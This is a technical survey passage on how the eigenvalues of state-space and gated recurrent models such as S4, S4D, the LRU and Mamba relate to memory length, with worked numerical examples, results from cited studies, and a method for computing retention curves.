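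*The Illusion of State* (Dadwal, 2026) states the general law that a state-space model's memory decays over k steps in proportion to k^(m−1)ρ^k, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude and m is the size of the dominant Jordan block. The eigenvalue still gives the eventual decay rate, since the ratio of each value to the previous one approaches ρ, but it doesn't show how much memory is left by the time decay reaches that rate. Dadwal also reports experiments in which defective matrices improved associative recall but impaired counting, which requires the model to track several quantities independently.

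Two nearly equal eigenvalues with large opposing weights have almost the same effect as an exactly repeated eigenvalue, which is vanishingly rare in trained matrices. For example, eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.89 with weights of 100 and −100 give a kernel that peaks at about 3.7, close to the Jordan block's 3.9. A list of these eigenvalues would show two ordinary modes.

### The HiPPO matrix

S4's starting matrix, HiPPO-LegS, is an example from practice. With rows n and columns k counted from zero, its entries are −(n + 1) on the diagonal, −√((2n + 1)(2k + 1)) below it and zero above. Because the matrix is triangular, its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, −1 to −N. These are continuous-time rates, so under zero-order hold a layer with 64 dimensions would have time constants from 1/(64Δ) to 1/Δ tokens.

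S4 writes this matrix as a normal part minus a correction. With two dimensions, the matrix and its normal part are

A = [−1, 0; −1.73, −2], normal part = [−0.5, 0.87; −0.87, −0.5]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvalues of A are −1 and −2, while those of the normal part are −0.5 ± 0.87i. At any size, the normal part has −1/2 along its diagonal and entries of opposite sign on either side, which gives every eigenvalue the real part of −1/2 that S4D keeps, and every mode a time constant of 2/Δ tokens.

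The two spectra have almost nothing in common, yet with a large state the two matrices produce nearly the same kernels. This happens because the correction is ½BBᵀ, where B is the HiPPO input vector with entries √(2n + 1), and HiPPO defines the state h so that Bᵀh reconstructs the current input x. Subtracting ½B(Bᵀh) from the update is therefore nearly the same as subtracting ½Bx, which leaves the normal part with its input halved. In the limit of a large state, the modes of the normal part interfere so that an old input fades at rate 1, twice as fast as any single mode.

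Reading the diagonal of A entry by entry is just as misleading. The last of 64 entries has a rate of −64 and would fade almost at once on its own, but all the earlier entries feed into it. For a single input in the distant past, entry n of the state has a magnitude of √(2n + 1) × e^(−t), where t is the time since the input in the continuous-time units. The last entry's magnitude is therefore 11 times that of the first, whose rate is −1.

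### What a diagonal layer leaves in place

A diagonal transition matrix is always normal, because every entry of the state is a mode. The state in S4D and the LRU therefore shows none of the transient growth described above, but the kernel still can. Orvieto, De and colleagues (2023) note in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* that merging the eigenvector matrix of a diagonalisable recurrence into the projections around it doesn't change what the network computes. If the original transition matrix is far from normal, the merged B and C contain the large opposing coefficients that reproduce its growth.

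A block's short convolution is a delay line a few tokens long, but stacking layers matters more. If one recurrence with λ = 0.9 feeds another, the pair's kernel is (k + 1) × 0.9^k. The mean lag, which is the kernel-weighted average age of the inputs, doubles from 9 to 18 steps. Together the two layers form a defective system with a repeated eigenvalue of 0.9, so Dadwal's law applies to a stack of diagonal layers even though it adds nothing for a single one. A chain of 24 such layers has a mean lag of 216 steps and a standard deviation of 46. It behaves like a blurred delay line, although each layer on its own has a time constant of 9.5 steps.

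Real networks often have residual connections, which let the signal skip layers. In the two-layer example, these lower the mean lag only slightly, from 18 steps to 16.4. The nonlinear layers in between also make any single kernel an approximation. Even so, the slowest mode in any one layer is not a reliable limit on the whole model's memory.

### Decay and loss of information

An input can sometimes be recovered even when little of it remains in the state. If a mode with eigenvalue 0.9 receives a single input and nothing after it, 0.0027% of that input remains after 100 steps, and dividing by 0.9^100 restores it exactly.

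The same holds for several inputs at once. Orvieto and colleagues show that a diagonal recurrence that starts from zero can preserve all its inputs if it has at least as many modes as inputs, its eigenvalues are distinct, and each mode receives the input. This works because the state is an invertible matrix times the list of inputs. For example, if u₁ and then u₂ enter a layer with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4, the state is (0.5u₁ + u₂, 0.4u₁ + u₂). Ten times the difference between its entries is u₁, so recovering u₁ doesn't require slow modes.

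The weakness is that the factor of ten also multiplies any error in the state. The factor rises to 100 with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.89, and falls to one half with 1 and −1. Eigenvalues spread around the unit circle work best, because each mode turns at a different speed and the traces stay easy to tell apart. This fits Orvieto and colleagues' finding that complex eigenvalues near the unit circle make storage much easier, although real ones suffice in principle.

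A continuing stream always has more past inputs than the network has modes. White and colleagues show that without noise, the memory function M(k) sums to N over all lags, the maximum possible. For random matrices, they expect fast decay to give nearly perfect recall of the last N inputs, because older inputs have faded too far to interfere. However, the readout then needs coefficients that grow exponentially with N, which makes the memory unusable in a large network.

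With even a little noise, memory lasts longest when the eigenvalues have an intermediate magnitude. White and colleagues simulated rotations in 400 dimensions, shrunk by a common factor at each step, with noise of variance 0.0001. The lag at which M(k) falls below one half was longest when the eigenvalues had a magnitude of about 0.99, a time constant of 99 steps. Slower modes shortened this lag because old inputs piled up and obscured recent ones. For very large networks with a small, fixed noise variance ε, they find that the longest attainable lag is about 1/(eε), where e is 2.718. That gives 37 steps at a variance of 0.01 and 368 at 0.001, and adding more dimensions does not increase these limits.

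Eigenvalues of magnitude one have an infinite time constant, but continuing noise still makes past inputs harder to recover. Lee's results imply that in a pure rotation, the Fisher information about each input falls as 1/n, where n is the number of steps so far. After 1,000 steps, every input still has its full size in the state, but the Fisher information about it is a thousandth of its initial value.

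Most trained layers run without injected noise, but they do round their results. Suppose a mode has eigenvalue 0.9 and a state typically between 2 and 4 in size. If the state is stored in bfloat16, rounding can change it by up to 0.008 at each step, and what remains of an input of size one falls below that after 46 steps. In float32, the remainder falls below the rounding error after 151 steps, even though the time constant is 9.5 steps in both cases.

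A state can also retain information that the layer's own readout can no longer recover. Lee trained a decoder on a stored state, then let the state evolve under a known, invertible transition with no new inputs or noise. The decoder's accuracy fell to chance although the information was unchanged, and adjusting the decoder for the transition restored its decisions. A probe may therefore fail at a long lag because it was trained at a different one.

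### Hankel singular values

The Hankel matrix, from control theory, gives a measure of memory that covers both what enters the state and what the output can use of it. It maps any sequence of past inputs to the outputs a layer produces after the input is switched off. Its entry in row i and column j, counted from zero, is the kernel value K(i + j). Its singular values give the strength of each independent connection between past inputs and later outputs.

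They can be computed without forming the infinite matrix. For a stable layer, define two sums over all k ≥ 0:

W_c = Σ A^k B Bᵀ(Aᵀ)^k

W_o = Σ (Aᵀ)^k Cᵀ C A^k

The first, the controllability Gramian W_c, measures how strongly inputs drive each direction of the state. The second, the observability Gramian W_o, measures how strongly each direction affects later outputs. The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_c W_o. A change of coordinates alters both sums but not these eigenvalues, so the Hankel singular values are the same whether a model is written in diagonal form, as a HiPPO matrix or as a chain.

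If the output of the 64-cell register is its last cell, both sums are the identity matrix and all 64 singular values equal one. If the output is the first cell, one singular value equals one and the rest are zero, because the output never depends on the other 63 inputs in the state. The eigenvalues are zero in both cases.

The measure also works when modes share a kernel. In the earlier example of a fast mode at 0.9 and a weakly weighted slow mode at 0.999, the Hankel singular values are 5.28 and 0.48. The slow component has negligible energy, but it links past inputs to future outputs about a tenth as strongly as the fast one does. When modes have opposing weights, the measure also accounts for their cancellation, which scoring each mode separately misses.

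In a blog post, Thapliyal suggests that how quickly the Hankel singular values drop off indicates how much memory a task requires, but this is an informal observation, and it concerns the number of state dimensions rather than time. A single mode at 0.999 has one Hankel singular value and a trace that lasts for thousands of steps, while the register has 64 values and a trace that lasts for 64 steps. Finding how far back a layer reaches still requires computing its kernel.

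## Where does training leave the eigenvalues of a fixed recurrence, and why?

The eigenvalues of a trained model can show how much memory a task needs only if the task determined their final values. They may instead have stayed close to their initial values, or moved only as far as the optimiser could safely move them. For fixed recurrences, the evidence suggests that the final eigenvalues depend mainly on the initial values and the optimiser. The task has a clearer effect on the weights that combine the modes into a kernel.

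### Starting on a ring

Orvieto and colleagues built the LRU in stages, which helps to separate these influences. They first removed the nonlinearity from a standard recurrent network, leaving a dense linear recurrence whose matrix was initialized with random Gaussian entries. The eigenvalues of a large matrix of this kind spread evenly over the unit disk, so only 2% of them have a magnitude above 0.99, which corresponds to a time constant above 99.5 steps. The next version used a diagonal matrix with initial eigenvalues drawn from the same disk, and later versions drew them from a ring between two chosen radii.

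The table gives test accuracy in percent on four Long Range Arena tasks, averaged over three runs of a six-layer network.

| Version | sCIFAR | ListOps | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 72.2 | 50.4 | chance | chance |
| Diagonal, learns real and imaginary parts | 86.5 | 58.8 | chance | chance |
| Diagonal, learns magnitude and phase | 85.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | chance |
| Same, with magnitude always below one | 87.2 | 59.4 | 93.5 | chance |
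| Same, with a tuned ring | 88.1 | 59.4 | 94.4 | chance |
| Same, with normalised inputs (LRU) | 89.0 | 60.2 | 95.1 | 94.2 |

The dense and diagonal versions can compute the same functions and start with the same spread of eigenvalues, but the diagonal one scored 14 points higher on sCIFAR, where the task is to classify colour images presented pixel by pixel. This is probably because gradient descent moves the parameters differently in the two versions. On the benchmark's two text tasks, Text and Retrieval, the dense version was already within a point of the finished LRU.

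The LRU keeps |λ| below one by learning a number p and setting |λ| = exp(−e^p). Since the time constant is τ = −1/ln|λ|, p equals −ln τ. Changing p by 0.1 therefore changes τ by about 10%, whether τ is 10 steps or 10,000.

The best starting ring differed between tasks:

| Task | Radii of the ring | Time constants (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Retrieval | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.4 to 9.5 |
| ListOps | 0 to 0.99 | 0 to 99.5 |
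| sCIFAR, Pathfinder | 0.9 to 0.999 | 9.5 to 999.5 |
| Path-X | 0.999 to 0.9999 | 999.5 to 9,999.5 |

Orvieto and colleagues found these rings by trying several and comparing the results, so the task influenced the spectrum through a hyperparameter search before gradient descent began. The order of the rings may still partly reflect how much memory each task needs.

The best ring also depended on the parameterisation. On sCIFAR, the best outer radius was 0.9 with unconstrained eigenvalues and 0.99 when their magnitudes had to stay below one. When the inputs were also normalised, 0.99 and 0.999 tied for the best score. The longest time constant in the best initialisation therefore rose from 9.5 steps to at least 99.5 on the same task. The accuracies differed little, at 87.9%, 88.1% and 89.0% respectively.

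The training settings also tend to keep the eigenvalues near their starting values. Orvieto and colleagues trained the recurrence with a learning rate between a tenth and a half of the base rate, and exempted it from weight decay, which pulls other parameters towards zero.

### Why slow modes are hard to train

In a mode with eigenvalue λ, an input from k steps ago contributes λ^k times its size to the state. The derivative of λ^k with respect to λ is kλ^(k−1), whose maximum over k is about 3.9 for an eigenvalue of 0.9 and 368 for 0.999. A small change to a slow mode's eigenvalue therefore greatly changes how much the mode retains of distant inputs.

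The state itself also grows as |λ| approaches 1. If the inputs are independent with variance one, the state's variance settles at 1/(1 − |λ|²). For a real eigenvalue, the derivative of the state with respect to λ has a standard deviation of √((1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³).

| Eigenvalue | Variance of the state | Sensitivity to λ | Sensitivity to ln τ, with normalised input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 16 | 0.67 |
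| 0.99 | 50 | 501 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 15,815 | 0.71 |

As λ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the variance grows tenfold and the sensitivity to λ grows about 32-fold. A learning rate that suits the fast modes can therefore be far too large for a slow one.

The last column shows the combined effect of two features of the LRU. The model learns ln τ, and it multiplies the input to each mode by a normalisation factor that starts at √(1 − |λ|²), which brings the variance of the state back to one. With both features, fast and slow modes respond almost equally to a training step of a given size. This helps explain why slower starting rings became usable on sCIFAR.

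The factor is based on the assumption that successive inputs are uncorrelated. If every input equals one, the state of a mode with eigenvalue 0.999 grows to 1,000, and multiplying by the factor of 0.045 only reduces it to 45.

### Do the magnitudes move?

Guan and colleagues, whose preprint supplied the memory function used earlier, trained S4D models from five sets of starting eigenvalues: S4D-Lin, S4D-Inv, random eigenvalues, evenly spaced real ones, and complex pairs with evenly spaced magnitudes. S4D-Inv sets the rates to −1/2 + i(N/π)(N/(2n + 1) − 1), which concentrates the modes at low frequencies. They report that on Pathfinder, a task of deciding whether a path joins two points in an image, the eigenvalue magnitudes were almost one at the start and stayed there.

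They also trained each model with its eigenvalues fixed, using six random seeds per setting. With S4D-Inv or S4D-Lin, fixing the eigenvalues gave a higher best score on four of the six Long Range Arena tasks and a higher worst score on five. On Path-X, it raised the best S4D-Lin score from 92.6% to 93.3%. The largest gain was on Retrieval, from 84.3% to 90.3%, but this was probably due to a problem with the trainable runs, since Orvieto and colleagues' trainable S4D scored 89.5% on that task.

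Training the eigenvalues helped more when their initial values were poor. With random initial values, the best score on image classification was 73.3% when the eigenvalues were fixed and 82.0% when they were trained. Fixed S4D-Inv eigenvalues scored 87.3%, so training made up only part of the difference.

Other studies found substantial movement. The conference paper *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models* (Yu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared S4D's parameters before and after 100 epochs of training on sCIFAR. On average, the imaginary parts of the continuous-time rates changed by 1.4%, while the real parts changed by about 1,000 times their starting size. The real parts started at −0.5. If they stay negative, as S4D's usual parameterisation ensures, a move towards slower decay can change them by at most 100%. An average this large must therefore come from modes whose decay became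 much faster.

In *Autocorrelation Matters*, Liu and Li (2025) initialized a tenth of the real parts in S4D to zero, so those modes didn't decay at first. After training on the six Long Range Arena tasks, between 1.3% and 4.3% of all real parts were zero or positive. More than half of the modes that started without decay had therefore gained some, but these percentages don't show how much.

The choice of axis explains part of the disagreement. The magnitudes of S4D's initial eigenvalues all look close to one, although their time constants differ by up to a hundredfold. When a mode's time constant triples from 500 to 1,500 tokens, its magnitude rises only from 0.998 to 0.9993. Guan and colleagues' results suggest that such changes occurred, because training lengthened the memory functions on Pathfinder even though the magnitudes appeared unchanged.

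But the axis can't explain a thousandfold change. At Δ = 0.01, a real part of −500 gives a magnitude of 0.007, which would be obvious on any plot. Differences between the tasks may explain the rest, or a few extreme modes may dominate Yu and colleagues' average. Their averages also leave out Δ, which affects the time constant as much as the real part does. Plotting log τ for every mode before and after training, on both tasks, would settle the question.

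### The curse of memory

Gradient descent has difficulty lengthening a short memory because distant inputs barely affect the gradient. Suppose the correct output depends on the input from k = 200 steps ago, which a mode with eigenvalue λ scales by λ^k. The derivative of this factor with respect to λ, kλ^(k−1), is about 27 when λ is 0.99 but only 0.00000016 when λ is 0.9. The distant input can therefore help training slow a mode's decay only if the mode's memory already reaches most of the way back to that input.

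Guan and colleagues derive a general version of this result for a layer with fixed eigenvalues, a linear readout and independent random inputs. If the memory function is zero at some lag, the target's dependence on that lag has no effect on the gradient. They conclude that a layer should start with the longest possible memory, even if it recalls each input less accurately, because even a weak trace of an input can contribute to the gradient. If training can change the eigenvalues, improving recall at lag 80 might also create some at lag 100, but only as a side effect. In their Pathfinder experiments, the random and evenly spaced schemes had shorter memories after training than S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin had before it.

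A slow mode with a time constant of τ steps needs an eigenvalue about 1/τ below one, so the margin for error shrinks as the memory lengthens. Adding 0.001 to an eigenvalue of 0.9 barely changes how fast the mode fades, but adding it to 0.999 gives a mode that never fades, and adding more makes the state grow without limit.

The "curse of memory" is the difficulty that recurrent models have with long-term dependencies. Liu and Li, summarising earlier work, say that it affects both how well these models can approximate a target and how well they can learn it. Their example is a target kernel with a sudden spike at a long lag, such as one that returns the first token at the end of the sequence. A kernel made of decaying exponentials has mostly decayed by that lag.

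*StableSSM*, by Wang and Li (2024), proposes stable reparameterisation to alleviate the curse. With this technique, the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number, and a fixed function converts it into an eigenvalue that is always stable. The LRU's exp(−e^p) is one such function, so an error in p can't push the eigenvalue past one.

Even with reparameterisation, the gradient from distant inputs is tiny. For a mode at 0.9, the derivative of λ^k with respect to p has a magnitude of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at lag 200. Optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients, but rescaling doesn't separate a signal this weak from the much larger contributions of nearby inputs. On Path-X, the LRU still needed its eigenvalues initialised in a ring close to the unit circle, where modes decay slowly.

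Liu and Li instead start some modes without any decay. In one experiment, a layer with 32 state dimensions had to add the first and last tokens of a 128-token sequence, which requires a distant spike in the kernel to pick up the first token. The layer learned this spike when the real parts of its eigenvalues started at zero, but struggled when they started at −0.5. Their modified S4D, with a tenth of its real parts starting at zero, averaged 87.1% on the Long Range Arena, compared with 84.9% for the baseline.

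That comparison probably overstates the benefit. The baseline scores match the published S4D results, including 92.0% on Path-X, where the modified version scored 97.6%. But Orvieto and colleagues reached 97.5% with an ordinary S4D in their own training set-up.

### How the input sets the step size

The starting time constants depend on Δ, and the best Δ depends partly on the statistics of the input. Liu and Li show this with a bound on the expected squared output at the end of a sequence:

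E[y_L²] ≤ Δ² m² L ρ

Here L is the sequence length and m is the number of state dimensions. The last factor, ρ, is the largest eigenvalue of the input's autocorrelation matrix, whose entries measure how strongly the values at each pair of positions vary together. For inputs with an average squared value of 1, ρ is 1 if they are uncorrelated and L if the sequence is constant. To keep the output from growing with L, Δ should therefore be proportional to 1/√L for uncorrelated inputs and 1/L for constant ones.

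For a sequence of 1,024 tokens and a constant of proportionality of one, these rules give step sizes of about 0.031 and 0.001. An eigenvalue with a real part of −1/2 then has a time constant of 64 or 2,048 tokens. Two layers whose tasks require the same memory could therefore start with time constants that differ by a factor of 32 because their inputs are correlated differently.

Liu and Li found that ρ grew almost in proportion to the sequence length L in sequences of image pixels, which supports the common choice of 1/L as the smallest step size. But on a copying task with random inputs, the usual range of 1/L to 0.1 consistently did worse than a range that started at 1/√L.

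The bound matters most for modes that don't decay. With real parts of −0.5, the output stayed stable under all four scaling rules that Liu and Li tried, but with real parts of zero, it grew with the length L of image sequences unless Δ shrank as 1/L.

### Why the frequencies stay put

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, training hardly changed the imaginary parts of S4D's rates. Their analysis traces this to the gradient for a mode's imaginary part, which depends mainly on the layer's errors at frequencies close to the mode's own. The influence of errors at other frequencies falls roughly with the square of their distance from the mode's frequency, or faster, so a mode can easily settle in a nearby local minimum.

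They illustrate this with a single mode and a target that has a large peak at frequency −50, a small one at 50 and slight ripples around zero. If the mode started above about 24.5, it moved to the small peak, even though the peak at −50 was 25 times as high. If it started among the ripples, it stayed there.

This may also explain why the LRU needed starting phases near zero to solve Path-X. Orvieto and colleagues found that when the phases were spread around the whole circle, normalisation helped the model fit the training data, but it still didn't generalise.

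Yu and colleagues use the term "frequency bias" to describe the resulting preference for some frequencies over others. S4D's standard starting values put the imaginary parts at low frequencies, so the layer distinguishes slow variations in the input better than fast ones. Multiplying the starting imaginary parts by a constant shifts the range the layer can learn. On a greyscale version of sCIFAR, a small S4D model did best with a multiplier of four. Yu and colleagues raised S4D's average score on the Long Range Arena to 88.3% by tuning this multiplier and adding a filter that reweights frequencies.

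The spacing of the imaginary parts affects how quickly the readout learns. Liu and Li measure this with a condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. A high value means slow training. With S4D-Lin's spacing, their bounds put this number below about 7 for any number of modes. With real rates of −1, −2, −3 and so on, the condition number is 38 for two modes and grows exponentially as modes are added. However, widely spaced modes fit a target poorly if its frequencies lie close together.

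Changing Δ also changes the frequencies, so lowering it to lengthen a layer's memory slows the layer's oscillations. To separate the two effects, the preprint *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* proposes S4D-DFouT, a scheme that spaces the eigenvalues evenly around the circle and learns their decay separately.

### What the kernels learn

A layer can adapt to a task without moving its eigenvalues much, because the weights on the modes also shape the kernel. In Guan and colleagues' Pathfinder models, the readout weights changed substantially during training even when the eigenvalues were free to move. Yu and colleagues found that the products of S4D's input and output coefficients changed by an average of 118% on sCIFAR, while the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues changed by 1.4%.

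The resulting kernels can reflect the layout of the data. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* shows that S4D kernels trained on sCIFAR, when reshaped to match the image, emphasise the neighbours of the current pixel. Because the images are 32 pixels wide, the pixel directly above is 32 tokens back. A kernel that reaches back 100 tokens may therefore cover only the three rows above, and its reach in tokens overstates how much of the image it uses.

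The surrounding architecture matters too. *Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models* (2026) reports that kernels trained on a real-world task can favour low frequencies, high frequencies or a band in between, and that their long-range ability varies significantly with the architecture. For example, when Ravikumar and colleagues trained S4D models to detect code vulnerabilities, changing the layer's input moved the kernel to much lower frequencies on the same task.

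## How does input-dependent gating change the reading?

A fixed recurrence has one transition matrix, so it has one set of eigenvalues to convert into time constants. A gated recurrence has a new transition matrix at every token, and the eigenvalues of each matrix are called its pointwise eigenvalues. No single set of them determines how long an input lasts, because what survives from one token to a later one depends on all the transitions in between.

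### The accumulated step size

Mamba computes its step size from the current token's representation x_t:

Δ_t = softplus(w·x_t + b), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z)

A mode with the learned rate a then follows

h_t = exp(aΔ_t) h_(t-1) + (new input)

Softplus turns any number into a positive one, so with a negative a the factor always lies between zero and one. Multiplying the factors adds their exponents. The share of the state at step j that survives until step t, called the retention product, is therefore

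R(j, t) = exp(a(Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_t))

The sum in the inner brackets is the accumulated step size. With a = −1, twenty filler tokens at Δ = 0.01 add up to 0.2 and leave 82% of the original state. One more token at Δ = 2 raises the sum to 2.2 and leaves 11% of the original state.

The timescale therefore depends on both the learned rate a and Δ. With a = −1, the time constant is 100 tokens if every Δ is 0.01 and one token if every Δ is 1. The softplus input z only has to rise from −4.6 to 0.54 to raise Δ from 0.01 to 1. When z is well below zero, softplus is close to e^z, so lowering z by one makes the time constant about 2.7 times as long.

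All the modes in one Mamba channel share the same Δ_t, so the learned rates fix the ratios between their timescales. By default, these rates start at −1, −2, −3 and so on. If the mode with rate −1 keeps half of its content between two tokens, the mode with rate −4 keeps 0.5⁴, or about 6%, whatever the step sizes were.

Comparisons between layers are less reliable. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) plots the eigenvalues of exp(A) for each layer of a Mamba model and interprets them as the layer's ability to retain memory, while noting that Δ_t also varies. But exp(A) is the transition at Δ = 1, a hundred times the step size in the filler-token example, so the plot ranks layers by memory only if their step sizes are similar. If one layer's rates are twice as fast as another's but its step sizes are a tenth as large, its time constants are five times as long.

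### Overwriting and preserving

The step size also sets how strongly a token enters the state. As in the one-dimensional case shown earlier, the new state of a mode with a = −1 under zero-order hold is a weighted average of its old state and the new content b_t = B_t x_t.

| Δ_t | Weight of the old state | Weight of the new content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
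| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

*Beyond State Capacity* (2026), which studies why Mamba fails at retrieval, gives a simplified write rule in which the new content is Δ_t b_t. This rule agrees with the unsimplified one when Δ is small. At Δ = 5, it still erases the old state but writes b_t at five times its size, so a single token can dominate the state for longer than you would estimate from its retention product.

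Under either rule, a mode at Δ = 0 keeps its state unchanged and adds no new input, so it can't preserve an old input through a passage and record that passage at the same time. In Mamba, each channel has its own step size, so some channels can preserve old input while others record new input. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) describes Mamba-2 as using one decay factor for all the state dimensions within a head, so in that model the two tasks can only be split between heads.

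The choice of Δ_t also uses very little information. *Beyond State Capacity* points out that the decay, write and read parameters at step t all come from x_t alone. That input can carry context from earlier layers, but the decision to keep the layer's state depends on neither the state itself nor a question that arrives later.

### Why averages mislead

Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) prove in *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* that, for models with diagonal transitions, the product of the eigenvalues between two steps sets the gain from the earlier input to the later output. Converting the average of the eigenvalues into a time constant gives a different answer.

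Suppose that over 100 tokens a mode has 99 factors of 0.99 and one of 0.01, a near-complete reset.

| Calculation | Time constant (steps) | Implied share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average the 100 pointwise time constants | 98.5 | 36% |
| Average the eigenvalues, then convert | 50.0 | 13.5% |
| Average the logarithms, then convert | 17.9 | 0.37% |

The true share is the product of the factors, 0.37%. Using the average eigenvalue gives an estimate about 37 times as large. Any error from averaging is an overestimate, because the product depends on the geometric mean of the factors, and the arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean.

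Even the mean logarithm gives poor estimates over shorter stretches. It predicts that 33% of an input will remain after 20 steps, but the actual share is 82% if the reset falls outside those steps and 0.8% if it falls within them.

*MIRA*, a preprint by Luo, Ullah and colleagues (2026) that introduces a gated layer with oscillating modes, uses a pointwise timescale of this kind. It defines a horizon of −1/log r_t, where r_t is the decay factor at token t. In the example, this formula gives 99.5 steps at 99 of the tokens and 0.2 steps at the reset. Each value is the time constant the mode would have if every later token produced the same factor.

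A histogram of pointwise eigenvalues avoids averaging but loses the order of the tokens. Ten resets in a text of 1,000 tokens produce the same histogram wherever they occur. If they're evenly spaced, no input lasts longer than about 100 tokens, but if they're all at the start, the remaining 990 tokens pass without a reset.

### Retention curves

A retention curve plots the retention product, averaged over real inputs, against the number of elapsed time steps. Computing the curve for a model with diagonal transitions takes four steps.

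1. Run the trained model on real text of the length in question, and record Δ_t for every token in every channel or head.
2. Add up the logarithms of the decay factors: G_t = a(Δ_1 + … + Δ_t). The retention product for any pair of tokens is then exp(G_t − G_j).
3. For each lag, collect the products over many starting tokens and many texts.
4. Plot the mean and the median against the lag, together with, say, the 10th and 90th percentiles.

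The second step should sum logarithms rather than keep a running product. With the mean logarithm of −0.056 per token in the example above, a running product drops below the normal range of float32 after about 1,560 tokens. The calculation is otherwise close to one that the models already perform. Yang and colleagues write Mamba-2's parallel form with a table of ratios of cumulative decay products, and these ratios are Mamba-2's retention products.

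The percentiles matter because very different behaviour can produce the same mean. Suppose a layer's state never decays, but the layer erases it completely at a random 1% of tokens. The mean retention after k steps is 0.99^k, the same as for a fixed mode with a time constant of 99.5 steps. But each input stays fully present until a reset removes it, whereas in the fixed mode it fades gradually.

Variation between texts can also make the mean retention curve appear to have a slow tail. If a mode has a time constant of 10 tokens on half the texts and 1,000 on the other half, its retention at lag 100 is below 0.01% on the first half and 90% on the second, so the mean is 45%. The mean curve drops quickly and then flattens, much like the kernel of a layer with many timescales, although the mode decays as a simple exponential on any one text.

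Two further choices affect what the curve measures. The first is how to weight the starting tokens. A token with a very small Δ barely enters the state, so a curve that counts every token equally may mostly describe filler. Weighting each token by the size of its contribution to the state instead measures retention of the content that entered the state. The second choice is whether to include the readout, C_t. Mamba's decay factors never exceed one, so the retention product cannot rise as the lag grows. But C_t changes with every token, so an input that contributes nothing to the output at lag 50 can contribute strongly at lag 60.

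If a single number is needed, the accumulated step size supplies a reasonable one. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DAMI*, a preprint on how to initialise gated models, use the time constant under the name "e-folding time". To set it for each head of a Gated DeltaNet, they run a small sample of data through the model, average the softplus output over the sample, and choose the learned rate so that

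τ = 1/(|a| × average Δ)

This time constant is computed from the mean logarithm of the per-step decay. The exponential form assumes that the decay is nearly the same at every step, so it works for a head whose Δ varies little and fails for one that resets its state.

### When Δ cannot stay near zero

Slow decay in a gated model requires a long run of small steps. Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, a single-author preprint, examines what happens when a model can't sustain such a run, a condition Horbatko calls "failed freeze time". Formally, there is a constant c > 0 such that for every relevant pair of tokens j < t

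Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_t ≥ c(t − j)

Substituting this into the retention product gives

R(j, t) ≤ exp(−|a|c(t − j))

so memory decays at least exponentially with the number of elapsed tokens.

The retention product holds the step sizes fixed, but changing an input token also changes its step size. Horbatko therefore extends the bound to the full derivative of the output at step t with respect to the input at step j. This works because the block's parameters at each step depend only on that step's token. After step j, token j can affect the output only through the retained state, which shrinks by the same product. The proof leaves out the short convolution, through which a token also affects the parameters of the next few steps. Including it should change the constant in front of the exponential but not the decay rate.

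For a stack of N layers, the bound is proportional to

(1 + k)^(N−1) exp(−c*k)

where k is the lag and c* is the slowest decay rate among the layers. The power of k has the same origin as in a chain of fixed layers, where a signal can spend its time in any of them. It also makes the bound very loose. With 24 layers and c* = 0.01, the expression keeps rising until a lag of about 2,300 tokens, so it shows that memory must eventually vanish but puts almost no limit on a context of 2,000.

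Horbatko states that gated models don't automatically forget exponentially, and the theorem's assumption excludes models that successfully preserve information. The reason to expect this assumption to hold is that relevant and irrelevant tokens can have similar representations. The model then gives them similar step sizes and may overwrite something it needed. Even a low error rate is enough to cause exponential forgetting. If one token in every hundred wrongly receives Δ = 1, the accumulated step size grows by at least 0.01 per token on average, and a mode with a = −1 retains less than 0.005% of its initial value after 1,000 tokens.

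In Mamba itself, some positive c exists as long as the layer's inputs are bounded, as Horbatko assumes, because softplus never returns exactly zero and Δ then can't fall below some minimum. But c can be too small to matter much in practice. If z never drops below −10, the minimum Δ is 0.000045, which allows a mode with a = −1 a time constant of up to 22,000 tokens. That decay is still exponential, but it would hardly affect a model with a context of 4,000 tokens. Estimating c requires the same record of step sizes as computing a retention curve.

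Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, reach the same exponential law from a different premise. They argue that numerical stability requires the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the transitions to be below one by some margin on average. This premise is doubtful for Mamba, because Horbatko proves that under zero-order hold each update is a weighted average, which keeps the state bounded without a margin, however small the steps are. If the average does lie below one, exponential decay follows for diagonal transitions but not for others, because the eigenvalues of separate non-diagonal matrices don't limit their product.

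### Transitions that do not commute

Consider two matrices:

M = [0, 2; 0, 0] and N = [0, 0; 2, 0]

Like the shift register's matrix, N and M have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice in a row erases any state. But when they alternate, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, 2) under N and then (4, 0) under M, doubling at every step. With 0.99 in place of 2, the state decays with a time constant of 99.5 steps, although the eigenvalues at each step imply that nothing survives even one.

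This happens because M and N don't commute, so MN and NM are different matrices. When two matrices have the same eigenvectors, they commute, and the eigenvalues of their product are the products of their corresponding eigenvalues. Diagonal matrices all share the coordinate axes as eigenvectors, which is why the retention products of Mamba and Mamba-2 are exact. Rickenbach and colleagues therefore limit their result to fixed or diagonal transitions, and note that pointwise eigenvalues don't in general determine the behaviour of time-varying systems.

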